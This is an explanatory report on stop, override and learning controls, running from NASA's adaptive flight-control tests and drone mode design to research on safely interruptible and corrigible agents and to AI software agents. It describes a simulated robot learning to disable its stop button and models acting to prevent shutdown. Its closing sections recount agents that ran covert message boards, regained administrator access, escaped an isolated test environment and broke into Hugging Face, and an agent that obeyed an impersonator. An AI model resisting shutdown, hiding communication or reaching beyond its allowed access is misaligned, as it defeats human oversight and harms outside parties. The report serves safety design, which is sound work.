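| 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

Learning gave Pilot A one small improvement and made the aircraft clearly worse for Pilot B in two of his three cases. Pilot B ran into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. A pilot can cause one without being careless, much as the remote pilot did in the link-delay example.

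Pilot A's two ratings without learning show that a pilot's practice can affect the results of such tests. On his first attempt, he found the aircraft unpredictable and had to be very careful with the stick. A fault in a flight control channel then ended the flight before he could try the same failure with the network on. When he tried the failure again on a later flight, still with learning off, his rating improved from 5 to 3. If the first flight had continued, he might well have credited the network with an improvement that came from his own practice.

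Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This may have affected the network, because a diagonal movement makes pitch and roll errors occur together. In effect, the pilot and the software were both adapting to the same failure, and each was changing the conditions for the other.

The recorded weights helped the engineers find the cause of the roll oscillation. A weight that fed roll commands into the pitch controls had grown large, which reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. In a computer model, changing a different weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal roll response. That weight barely changed in flight because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation.

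The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw when flying a simulated healthy aircraft. This kept the network from overreacting to small errors but also blocked the correction that Pilot B needed. A smaller dead zone would have let the correction through, at the risk of making the system too sensitive.

In one of Pilot A's cases, the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30% near the aircraft's natural pitching frequency, and he said the aircraft felt less sluggish. Training the network beforehand with a short series of stick movements had mixed effects when he tracked a turning target. With the stabilator frozen 4 degrees away, it improved his rating for bringing the gunsight onto the target from 4 to 3, but with the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away, it worsened the rating from 3 to 5.

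### A second version of the network

Burken and colleagues traced part of the oscillation problem to one of the network's inputs. The software fed the network a correction calculated from the same tracking error that drove the learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction.

Delay made this worse, because the learning computer's commands took four or five computing cycles, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to take effect. Whenever the pilot moved the stick, the aircraft lagged behind the reference model, and the software treated the lag as an error to correct. The weight grew, the controls became more sensitive and the aircraft began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster, even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

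The second version dropped that input. It also slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres, used one dead zone for each axis instead of one for each weight, and added the gradual decay of the weights. The team then froze the stabilator at its normal position and compared the second version with the first and with no learning. In rapid rolls from one bank angle to another, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with the first version, and 7 with the second. The average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without learning, 5 with the first version and 3 with the second.

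The first version's mediocre average rating of 5 comes from a 3 by Pilot A and a 7 by Pilot B. An operator choosing whether to leave learning on would care more about the 7. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more ratings to reach a firm conclusion. The smaller roll error is better evidence, though pilots never repeat a manoeuvre exactly.

### Limits on the network's commands

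The network ran on a single computer with no backup. NASA was most concerned about a hardover, in which a fault suddenly commands a large movement of a control surface and keeps commanding it. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe two safeguards in the aircraft's main flight computers, which had four redundant channels.

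The simpler monitor tracked the aircraft's motion. If, for example, the angle of attack exceeded 12 degrees or the aircraft left its permitted speed range, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned to the conventional control laws. In a simulated nose-up hardover, this happened too late. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up and peaked at about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration didn't reach its limit.

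NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. The command can change quickly within a window, which moves slowly to stay centred on it. This allows fast, small corrections and slow, large ones, such as rebalancing the aircraft when a tail surface is frozen.

A command that moves too far too fast reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then restricts it to the window's drift rate, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. A command outside a wider fixed range disengages the network immediately. In the simulated hardover that had reached 10.5 g, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

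With normal piloting, the limiter caused no needless disengagements in the 2006 flights, though it disengaged the network a few times during aggressive flying. In simulations of the largest failures, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network almost as soon as it had engaged. Larson and colleagues overcame this by replacing pre-programmed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot's, which compensated for the aircraft's poor stability.

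Real damage would have been a harder test of this safeguard. The engineers had chosen each failure, so they could set the window's drift rate to suit its type and size, which nobody could do in advance for a bird strike. Disengaging the network also ended the simulated failure, so the pilot had a healthy aircraft again. On a damaged aircraft, it would remove the learned correction and leave the damage, possibly while the pilot was manoeuvring hard to avoid something. The limiter would still be worth having because a hardover could break the aircraft within seconds, but the conventional control laws would also need testing with the damage present.

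### The F/A-18 testbed

NASA's next aircraft for this work was a modified F/A-18 fighter called the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes the three modes of its research system: disengaged, armed and engaged. Data pass between the production and research computers in all three, but the research software controls the aircraft only in the engaged mode. The pilot can press the autopilot disengage switch at any time to return to the production control laws.

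Researchers can therefore watch what experimental software would do before giving it control, though this check is less useful for software that learns than for ordinary software. While the production laws fly the aircraft, the experimental commands have no effect, so a learning rule would keep adjusting to errors that it couldn't reduce. Switching to the experimental software could then apply all those adjustments at once, as with the drone that learned in the background.

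The team first tested the baseline without any learning. Three pilots flew it for about five hours over six flights in late 2010, which Miller considers too little to explore it fully. They found the aircraft more sluggish in pitch than expected, and the simulation appeared to have overestimated the effect of the tail surfaces by 10 to 20%. Testing the baseline matters because it is what the pilot will have after switching the learning off.

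Hanson and colleagues then added three learning controllers to that baseline, as a mode the pilot could select in an emergency. They kept the controllers simple because simpler software is easier to verify. The simplest had essentially one learned value each for pitch and roll, which it changed in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by the aircraft's motion. The next also slowed learning during large motions and added a damping term. The most complex could also learn to cancel a disturbance that didn't depend on the aircraft's motion.

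In the simulator, the simplest controller worked very well when its learned values could represent the damage, but failed when they couldn't or when the pilot moved the stick rapidly. In those conditions, some error remained however much the controller learned, so it kept adjusting until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The NF-15B had a similar problem with the error caused by delay. In both the simulator and the NF-15B, the pilot's stick movements could drive the learning in a harmful direction, even without new damage.

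The extra terms that prevent this give the designer more numbers to tune and can make the software lose what it has learned. The damping term on the F/A-18 keeps reducing a learned value whenever the aircraft moves, even if the value is correct and the error is zero. The NF-15B's damping term acts only when there is an error. Setting the learning rate to zero would stop both learning and damping on either aircraft.

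Hanson and colleagues had two pilots fly all three controllers and the baseline, in precise tasks and violent manoeuvres, to look for harmful interactions between pilot and software. The simulated failures included a severe loss of damping, the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching or rolling. The team chose a speed and height at which no unexpected combination of control movements could overload the structure, and at which the pilots had room to recover from a loss of control. This safeguard is strong because it doesn't depend on predicting what the software will learn, but an aircraft in service can't always fly in such conditions.

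In NASA's later, more ambitious Learn-to-Fly project, small unpiloted aircraft used flight data to model their own aerodynamics in the air, and the software based its control commands on that model. The project aimed to replace much of the usual ground and flight testing. Switching learning off is harder on such an aircraft because there may be no validated baseline to return to. The designer would have to provide one, perhaps by having a remote pilot move the control surfaces directly.

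### Test pilots and operators in service

A handful of formation runs were enough to expose the NF-15B's roll oscillation, and the recorded weights were enough to trace its cause. But there were too few runs to estimate precisely how often the oscillation would happen. It appeared in two of the six runs with the stabilator frozen and learning on. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 78%, at 95% confidence. They weren't independent, since the same pilot flew both runs in which the oscillation appeared.

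The pilots also had advantages over an operator in service. They knew which failure was coming, and they had time to get used to each one because they worked up from mild failures to severe ones. Bomben and colleagues suggest having guest pilots fly the largest failures without this practice. That would give a truer first impression, but the guest pilots would still expect something to go wrong.

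These flight tests did not show whether an operator would know when to use the switch. The NF-15B pilots disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls because the test plan called for it, and the resulting jolts were mild. An operator in service would first have to suspect that the learning, rather than the damage or their own flying, was causing the problem, and Pilot A's ratings suggest that people could easily confuse these.

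Pilot B felt a heaving motion when the stabilator froze, and during the canard failure he could see the canards moving at the edge of his vision. A remote operator would have neither clue. The NF-15B's engineers had a control-room display of every weight and charts of how each was changing. An operator in service probably couldn't interpret 23 weights, but could use an alert when one reaches its cap. In Bosworth's repeated test, that alert would have come while the aircraft seemed to be flying better than before.

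## How the three controls affect one another

The NF-15B's pilots flew by hand while the software was learning, so the setting of one control affected how well another worked. In operational use, an operator could easily use all three controls within a few seconds by taking over a malfunctioning drone, ending its mission and switching learning off. Some combinations of settings are much more dangerous than others.

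### Eight combinations

This table is for a hypothetical drone that plans its own route, lands by itself and can learn in flight. "Aborted" means the drone has abandoned the mission and is heading for a safe state.

| Who is flying | Mission | Learning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Running | Off | Low, unless the drone or its surroundings have changed since the tests |
| Autonomy | Running | On | Moderate, because untested behaviour can take effect |
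| Autonomy | Aborted | Off | Low if the landing uses only validated behaviour, high if it relies on something learned |
| Autonomy | Aborted | On | High, because the landing routine can change during the landing |
| Operator | Running | Off | Low until the operator hands back control, since the original fault may still be there |
| Operator | Running | On | High, because the software can mistake the operator's flying for its own |
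| Operator | Aborted | Off | Low, provided the abort routine has stopped sending commands |
| Operator | Aborted | On | High, for the same reason as with the mission running, and with nothing to gain |

If a drone keeps learning while the operator steers, it can learn the wrong response to rudder commands. For example, the operator might take over to avoid a crane and hold 10 degrees of left rudder while the autopilot, still running in the background, commands 5 degrees of right rudder. If the learning software compares the autopilot's command with the drone's movement, it will learn that right rudder turns the drone left. The drone will steer the wrong way once the operator hands back control.

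The safety of an abort can also depend on what switching learning off does. Suppose a drone normally approaches the runway at 26 metres per second, 30% above its stall speed of 20. A new camera makes it 20% heavier, which raises the stall speed to 21.9, and the drone learns to approach at 28.5. The operator suspects a learning fault, switches learning off and aborts. If "off" restores the baseline, the drone will approach at only 19% above its stall speed. If it instead keeps the latest learned behaviour, the landing will rely on the software the operator suspects is faulty. The abort therefore needs its own landing routine, with an approach speed high enough for the heaviest load, even though that requires a longer runway.

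### Moving between combinations

Under the US Department of Defense's precept DSP-7, a machine should start in the intended state, change modes safely and verifiably, and prevent hazardous combinations of modes or transitions between them. It should reject any command that isn't valid in its current state, and the display should tell the operator immediately. A drone could therefore reject a command to switch learning on while somebody is flying it by hand.

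DSP-7 also says that the machine should be in a verified safe state before it changes modes, unless the new mode is "safer" in the circumstances. The exception is essential because an operator taking control of a failing drone can't wait for a check. The drone doesn't have time to work out which mode is safer either, so the designer has to decide beforehand. It is feasible to test every change, because the three controls have only eight combinations of settings. These allow 24 changes if one control changes at a time, or 56 if several can change together.

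If the override takes effect in 0.1 seconds but the learning computer needs a second to stop, the drone spends 0.9 seconds in a hazardous combination, with the override active and the computer still learning. At the NF-15B's rate of 80 updates a second, that is 72 updates. Delaying the override until learning stops would be worse, so the software should discard whatever it learned after the operator's command.

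A restart can also change the combination of settings without anyone commanding it. DSP-7's notes suggest resets for individual functions, so the learning computer might restart alone while the operator is flying the drone home. Even restoring the last saved setting could turn learning back on, if the operator switched it off during the restart. The computer should start with learning off and wait for the operator to confirm the learning mode, as in one of DSP-7's examples. The same example lets an autonomous machine use a pre-allowed state instead, which seems reasonable only if no operator is available.

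### An order of priority

When two commands conflict, the machine should generally follow the one that depends on the least equipment and software, because it is the least likely to involve whatever has failed. A termination system needs little more than its own receiver, battery and charge. A manual override needs the link and the operator, but not the autonomy. Flying home after an abort needs some of the autonomy and the mission needs all of it, while learning changes it. The order is therefore:

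1. Terminate
2. Manual override
3. Abort
4. Continue the mission
5. Learn

Each control suspends those below it, so an abort also stops learning. This is consistent with DSP-8, whose abort function covers machine learning. DSP-8 is stricter than OSP-11 because it requires a safe state after an abort. For example, a drone that stopped learning but kept a dangerous correction it had learned would comply with OSP-11 but not with DSP-8.

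The order settles conflicts, but operators should usually try the mildest command first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for AI agents, with interventions ranging from throttling and pausing, through isolation, to full termination. It also recommends being able to reverse an agent's actions, which none of the three controls can do. For example, a drone can't remove what it has sprayed on the wrong field.

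Ranking manual override above an abort gives the wrong result in a lorry yard. If a remote operator is reversing an unmanned lorry under manual control at 2 metres per second and a mechanic behind it presses the stop button on its side, the lorry keeps reversing. It travels 12 metres if the operator takes six seconds to notice and react. Braking at 2 m/s² as soon as the mechanic pressed the button would have stopped it within 1 metre.

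It was a mistake to treat the stop button like a command to fly home, because an emergency stop needs only the brakes. By the reasoning above, it should outrank manual override on any machine that can safely stand still. That rule works in the yard, but at a level crossing the same button could hold the lorry in front of a train. No fixed order of priority works in both places. The best compromise is probably to give the stop priority and the operator a deliberate way to release it.

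Putting learning last can also be wrong. On the NF-15B, the learning software worked between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so freezing it during manual flight would have removed the help a pilot needs in a damaged aircraft. An override should freeze learning only in the software the operator has replaced.

### How a robot learns to avoid being stopped

A machine can still learn that overrides happen even if its learning is frozen during them. In reinforcement learning, the software receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward over time. An operator who stops the machine cuts off reward it would have received. Unless the designer marks the stop as a special case, it becomes part of the experience the software learns from, just as a wheel slipping on ice would.

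In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) set out to keep learning software from avoiding or seeking interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take the same time, these interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting.

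Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 1 for a trip, and after each trip moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual reward. Rain stops the first trip and every second one after that:

| Trips so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of a trip | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

After 13 trips the estimate is below 0.6, and the robot stays indoors. It may stay there through the dry season too, because it no longer makes the trips that would correct the estimate. If it could learn to block the shutdown button, a trip would be worth 1 again.

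### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. They first change how the interruption works. When the operator intervenes, the system replaces the robot's choice of action with the operator's, so that going back inside counts as an action the robot took. The robot earned nothing for going back inside, and its estimate for carrying a box stays at 1. The chance of each action is then

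θ*I* × π_INT + (1 − θ*I*) × π

Here π is the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π_INT is the policy the operator imposes. *I* is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the robot then complies.

The robot's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any imposed policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule that still lets the robot learn to do the original task as well as possible. The robot should eventually act as if nobody will stop it again, however often people have stopped it before.

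The second part is the choice of learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that both store a value *Q* for each action in each state. After each step, they move that value towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q* of any action in the next state
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × the *Q* of the action that the robot actually takes next

The reward is *r*, and γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and each trip is counted separately, Q-learning bases the value of going outside on the best action available there, carrying a box, so the value stays at 1. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes next. Half the time the robot goes back in with nothing, so the value falls to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the formula from the robot's own policy, even if the operator has imposed a different action.

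Their proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each of which the robot can reach from any other. A drone that can crash doesn't satisfy this assumption. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state forever, and the result holds only in the long run, so it guarantees nothing about the first thousand flights. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the robot's description of the world can't include the robot itself or the shutdown signals.

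The proof requires θ to start below 1, so the robot sometimes ignores the operator. Otherwise it could never explore a state in which the operator always intervenes. One schedule in the proof sets θ = 1 − *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the robot ignores one stop in ten after 100 visits, and takes a million visits to reach the 99.9% that US ranges require of termination systems. With *c* = 0.001, it meets that figure from the first visit, but where the operator always intervenes it would explore a thousand times less often than with *c* = 1.

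Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. They add that scheduled stops need a different approach. For example, a robot that is stopped at 2 a.m. every night should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand.

### A virtual world behind the button

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning robot that learned to disable its stop button. The robot operated in a small simulated grid, where it earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person pressed the button about 50 times per 1,000-step trial, and remote control then moved the robot away from its work.

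This is consistent with the theorem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test problems, explains that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's action rather than force it to stay in the same state. Riedl and Harrison's robot probably learned from each removal as if its own action had caused it. A real emergency stop that cuts motor power could have the same effect, unless the software records the stop as a change of action.

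One solution connects the robot's software to a simulation whenever an operator presses the override button. The software receives simulated sensor data, controls a simulated robot and continues to earn reward while the operator drives the real robot. After the operator lets go, a copy of the software with learning off drives the real robot back to work. The original stays in the simulation until the real robot reaches a place that gives the highest reward the software has ever received, then takes over again.

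| Conditions | Reward per trial | Robot disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No presses | 9,967 | No |
| Presses only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with the virtual world | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world, but an immediate return to the real robot | 9,758 | No |

The gradual return matters because, in a version with the button in a different place and no penalty for being away from work, a robot that returned immediately learned to disable the button every time.

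Riedl and Harrison considered turning off learning at each stop, but if the stop ends the trial, the robot still receives less reward than it would with the button disabled. They have no proof that their own method, which uses a simulation, always works, and it would fail if the robot could inspect and change its own circuits. The simulation must also be indistinguishable from reality, which is easy for a grid but very hard for a drone in gusty air. If the operator pressed the button because the robot was doing something dangerous, a simulation that leaves out the danger will reward the robot for carrying on.

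### Learning from other machines' interruptions

A machine can also learn from interruptions to other machines. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the time it gains outweighs the small penalty for doing so. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake when it snows, even though his brake still works.

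When several machines adapt to one another, there may be no single best policy for each to learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions leave enough exploration and don't change what a machine learns from a given state and action. Q-learning meets this requirement if each machine records what all the others did, but not if each records only its own actions. Suppose two machines earn a reward only when they choose the same option. Machine A chooses 0, while B usually chooses 1 and tries 0 on 5% of turns. If an operator forces B to choose 1 on 90% of turns, A's chance of a reward falls from 5% to 0.5%, and a record of A's own actions doesn't show the cause.

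The proposed remedy is to signal every machine whenever an operator interrupts any of them, so that they all discard the data from that step. A large fleet would lose much of its data this way. With 20 machines, each interrupted at random on 5% of steps, every machine would discard 64% of its data.

Discarding data can also hide a danger. Suppose a shortcut saves time on 80 trips in 100, for a reward of 1, but on the other 20 it leads to a cliff edge, where the robot would fall if nobody stopped it, for a reward of −5. The shortcut's average reward is then −0.2, compared with 0.7 for the long way round. If the operator always stops the robot at the edge and the software deletes those trips, the shortcut's average reward appears to be 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out, but real operators often intervene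 because a step is turning out badly.

### When the operator wants the machine to learn

An operator who stops the robot at the cliff edge would like it to learn from being stopped. Safe interruptibility works against this, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct and that the robot has nothing to learn from interruptions. Their robot would learn about the cliff only on the rare occasions when it ignored the operator and drove over the edge. Even in the warehouse, the ideal robot would probably learn to stay inside when it rains. A safely interruptible robot that can't predict the rain goes out every time, so someone has to keep carrying it back inside.

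Langlois and Everitt (2021) identified a related drawback in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They proved that Q-learning ignores any difference between the action it chooses and the one the machine carries out, whatever the cause, so it also fails to detect and avoid damage to itself. Methods that search only for the highest total reward account for the difference, but they can learn to evade the operator. One version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, so Langlois and Everitt reject the earlier idea that the result depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following.

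A designer may be able to get both benefits by choosing what the software records. The drone with the bent rudder won't learn to avoid overrides if it records an operator's override as a different action. It can still learn to compensate for the bend if it compares its rudder commands with how it turns and records the bend as part of its surroundings.

Operators need a separate way to submit corrections. They could label each intervention "carry on as before" or "don't do that again", preferably afterwards, when there is time. The machine would ignore the first kind and store the second for engineers to validate, which is also consistent with DSP-13. This is slow, and operators will sometimes choose the wrong label, but the software doesn't have to infer why they intervened.

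### Later work

Recent researchers have mostly wanted more than safe interruptibility. They want software to be corrigible, meaning it has no incentive to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if software maximises its total discounted reward over time, no single reward signal can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class.

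Hudson, in work last revised in August 2026, seems to avoid that result by rewarding each action immediately, without adding up future rewards. The software can refuse a shutdown request at no cost. Its reward for an action is what it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a point where a shutdown request may arrive, or take a detour to a button that blocks such requests. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1:

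| Choice | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the best choice is to go straight there and accept requests. Hudson proves that this method works for nearly any goal, as long as every other way of blocking a request carries at least a small penalty for the software. It also worked in small grid worlds. A safety engineer might still object to giving the software a way to refuse requests, since a fault in its learned values could lead it to use that option. On a physical machine, this method should supplement a stop that bypasses the software.

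None of these results shows how a particular machine will respond to a stop halfway through a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to test this for software agents by replaying recorded tasks and adding shutdown requests at different points. Drone testers could similarly replay recorded flights in a simulator and try each of the 24 changes of control at every stage.

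## The same controls for AI software agents

A language model becomes a software agent when a program lets it use a computer, for example to run commands, edit files, send email or make payments. It should be easier to stop than a drone, which has momentum and can fall on people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, points out that the model only produces text. An ordinary program turns the text into actions, and whoever controls that program can halt the agent whatever the model writes.

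An agent often works on other people's computers, and stopping it does not undo what it has done there.

### Taking over the session

The nearest equivalent of a manual override is a person taking over the agent's session and finishing the task by hand. OpenAI offered this in Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. The user could take over the browser to type a password or card number, and OpenAI said the agent took no screenshots while the user was in control.

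It is hard to make sure that a software agent has lost authority after a person overrides it. Suppose an agent booking a trip has started a second agent to compare hotels and scheduled a job to buy train tickets at midnight. Taking over the browser gives a person control of only the browser, so the job will still buy the tickets. An override therefore has to suspend everything working on the task and show the person a list of what it suspended.

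Handing control back to the agent can also cause problems, much as the mismatched levers did at Nogales. If the person pays a £400 invoice by hand and the agent resumes from its earlier notes, it may pay the invoice again. The agent should check the account before it does anything else.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different control, which OpenAI uses for its own long-running agents. A monitor reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This is an abort with an option to resume rather than a manual override, since the user doesn't take over the agent's work.

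The user who makes that decision also wants the work finished. US test ranges avoid this conflict of interest by giving range safety staff control over a rocket's termination system. For an agent that can reach outside systems, a second person's approval is probably worth the delay.

### Why typing "stop" is not enough

When a user types "stop" into the chat, the message goes to the same software that may be misbehaving. AutoRally's software stop had the same weakness because it depended on the truck's own computer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so a limit set by the user in the first hour may have little effect by the tenth. In some tests, models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown.

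An agent can also obey too readily. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command sent as conversation is easy to ignore or forge, so the control should act on the program that runs the agent and check the identity of the person issuing the command.

### Ending processes and withdrawing access

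To terminate an agent, an operator has to end its processes and withdraw its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services. Otherwise, another program with a copy of a key can still use those services. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained some access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any of their runs.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a commercial product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no independent test of this.

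Credentials that expire quickly would help even if nobody gives a command. If a key lasts five minutes unless a control service renews it, the agent loses its access within five minutes of the service failing, which makes it roughly fail-passive. But an outage of the service would stop every agent, including those halfway through something important. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed a similar approach for hardware, with AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation.

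The order of the steps also matters. If an agent is attacking something, the operator should cut its network connection immediately, which resembles a Stop Category 0. If it is only doing the wrong task, the control program can block new actions, allow a few seconds for those in progress to finish, and then withdraw the credentials and end the processes, which is closer to Category 1.

### A safe state in the middle of a payment

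If an operator stops an agent after it sends a £400 payment but before the bank replies, the money may or may not have moved. Sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice, while assuming it went through could leave the supplier unpaid.

Payment software already has a remedy. The program gives each payment a unique reference and logs it before sending the payment. A person can then use the reference to ask the bank what happened. Repeating the payment does no harm, because the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference.

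Stopping one agent rarely interrupts a payment, but stopping a whole fleet often does. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and waits two seconds for each reply, it is in the middle of a payment about 0.5% of the time. Stopping 1,000 such agents at once would interrupt about five payments.

A software change can be harder to leave unfinished. If an agent is updating ten servers and stops after four, the mix of versions may work worse than either version alone, for instance because the new version writes records that the old one can't read. The operator needs a tested way to finish the update without the agent, or to reverse it. If the new version has already converted the customer records, finishing may be safer.

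| What the agent was doing | What the stop leaves behind | A reasonable safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Editing its own copy of some code | An unfinished copy that nobody uses | Keep the copy for inspection |
| Paying a supplier | A payment that may have gone through | Block new payments and check the reference with the bank |
| Updating ten servers | Four new versions and six old ones | Put all ten on one version by a tested route |
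| Sending 500 emails | 200 messages that nobody can recall | Cancel the rest and list who received one |

A software agent is therefore in a safe state when it can't start anything new, its credentials no longer work, and somebody knows the status of every action it has already sent. Only the last condition takes much effort to meet. Perez compares meeting it to shutting down a chemical plant in the right order, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions that somebody has to close one by one.

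### Memory and further training

A language model's weights don't normally change while it works, so in the FAA's terms it is "learned" rather than "learning". But an agent's earlier sessions can still affect its later behaviour through stored memories, files it leaves on shared computers, and later training on records of those sessions, and one switch won't necessarily cover all three.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, switching it off stopped ChatGPT from creating new memories or using existing ones. This returned ChatGPT to its baseline, but the stored memories remained until the user deleted them. Deleting a conversation did not delete the memories drawn from it, and a separate setting controlled whether OpenAI could use conversations for training. These distinctions are sensible, but a user who switched off only one setting could easily think that nothing was being kept.

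Events in July 2026 show why files and training matter. OpenAI reports that agents in its research environment had been using an internal software-package service as an unauthorised message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, but two days later agents set up another board. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board existed. It doesn't show that the training caused this, though that is an obvious suspicion. Rebuilding the service could not have removed anything the model had learned.

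On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. They had not been trained on the earlier agents' work. Returning to a validated baseline therefore means clearing shared storage as well as restoring an approved model.

OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and did the same for models derived from it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures amount to a company-wide learning switch that only OpenAI could operate. If OpenAI later trains on records of interrupted sessions, it will also need to deal with the problem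 that safe interruptibility addresses.

### The Hugging Face incident, June to July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These are the main dates in OpenAI's account, with times in UTC:

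| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they advise that the run need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline | 8 days after the alert |
| 7 July | The security tests resume | 2 days after the service went offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Within about a day of the restart |
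| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | From 14 days after the first alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 days after it ended |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert at OpenAI | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes after that alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 4 days after the disclosure |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report all work on the model family shut down | 3 days after the connection |
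| 29 July | They find another copy in use and shut it down | 6 days after that report |

A stop control is of little use if the people in charge regard the dangerous behaviour as part of the job. In June, OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff the day after agents had gained administrator access to the service. Staff traced the activity to the right test but let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Perez gives a comparison from aviation, where pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach but do so only about 3% of the time.

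Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws they had used, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI also began stopping its tests before it connected them to the intrusion. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's own data. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked for help revoking some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

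Knowing the source helped OpenAI decide how much to stop. Until 20 July, it was dealing with a faulty test. Afterwards it shut down the models themselves, and the copy it found on 29 July shows how hard it is to be sure that a shutdown is complete.

During the delay of five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the rule had applied that day, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, before either event.

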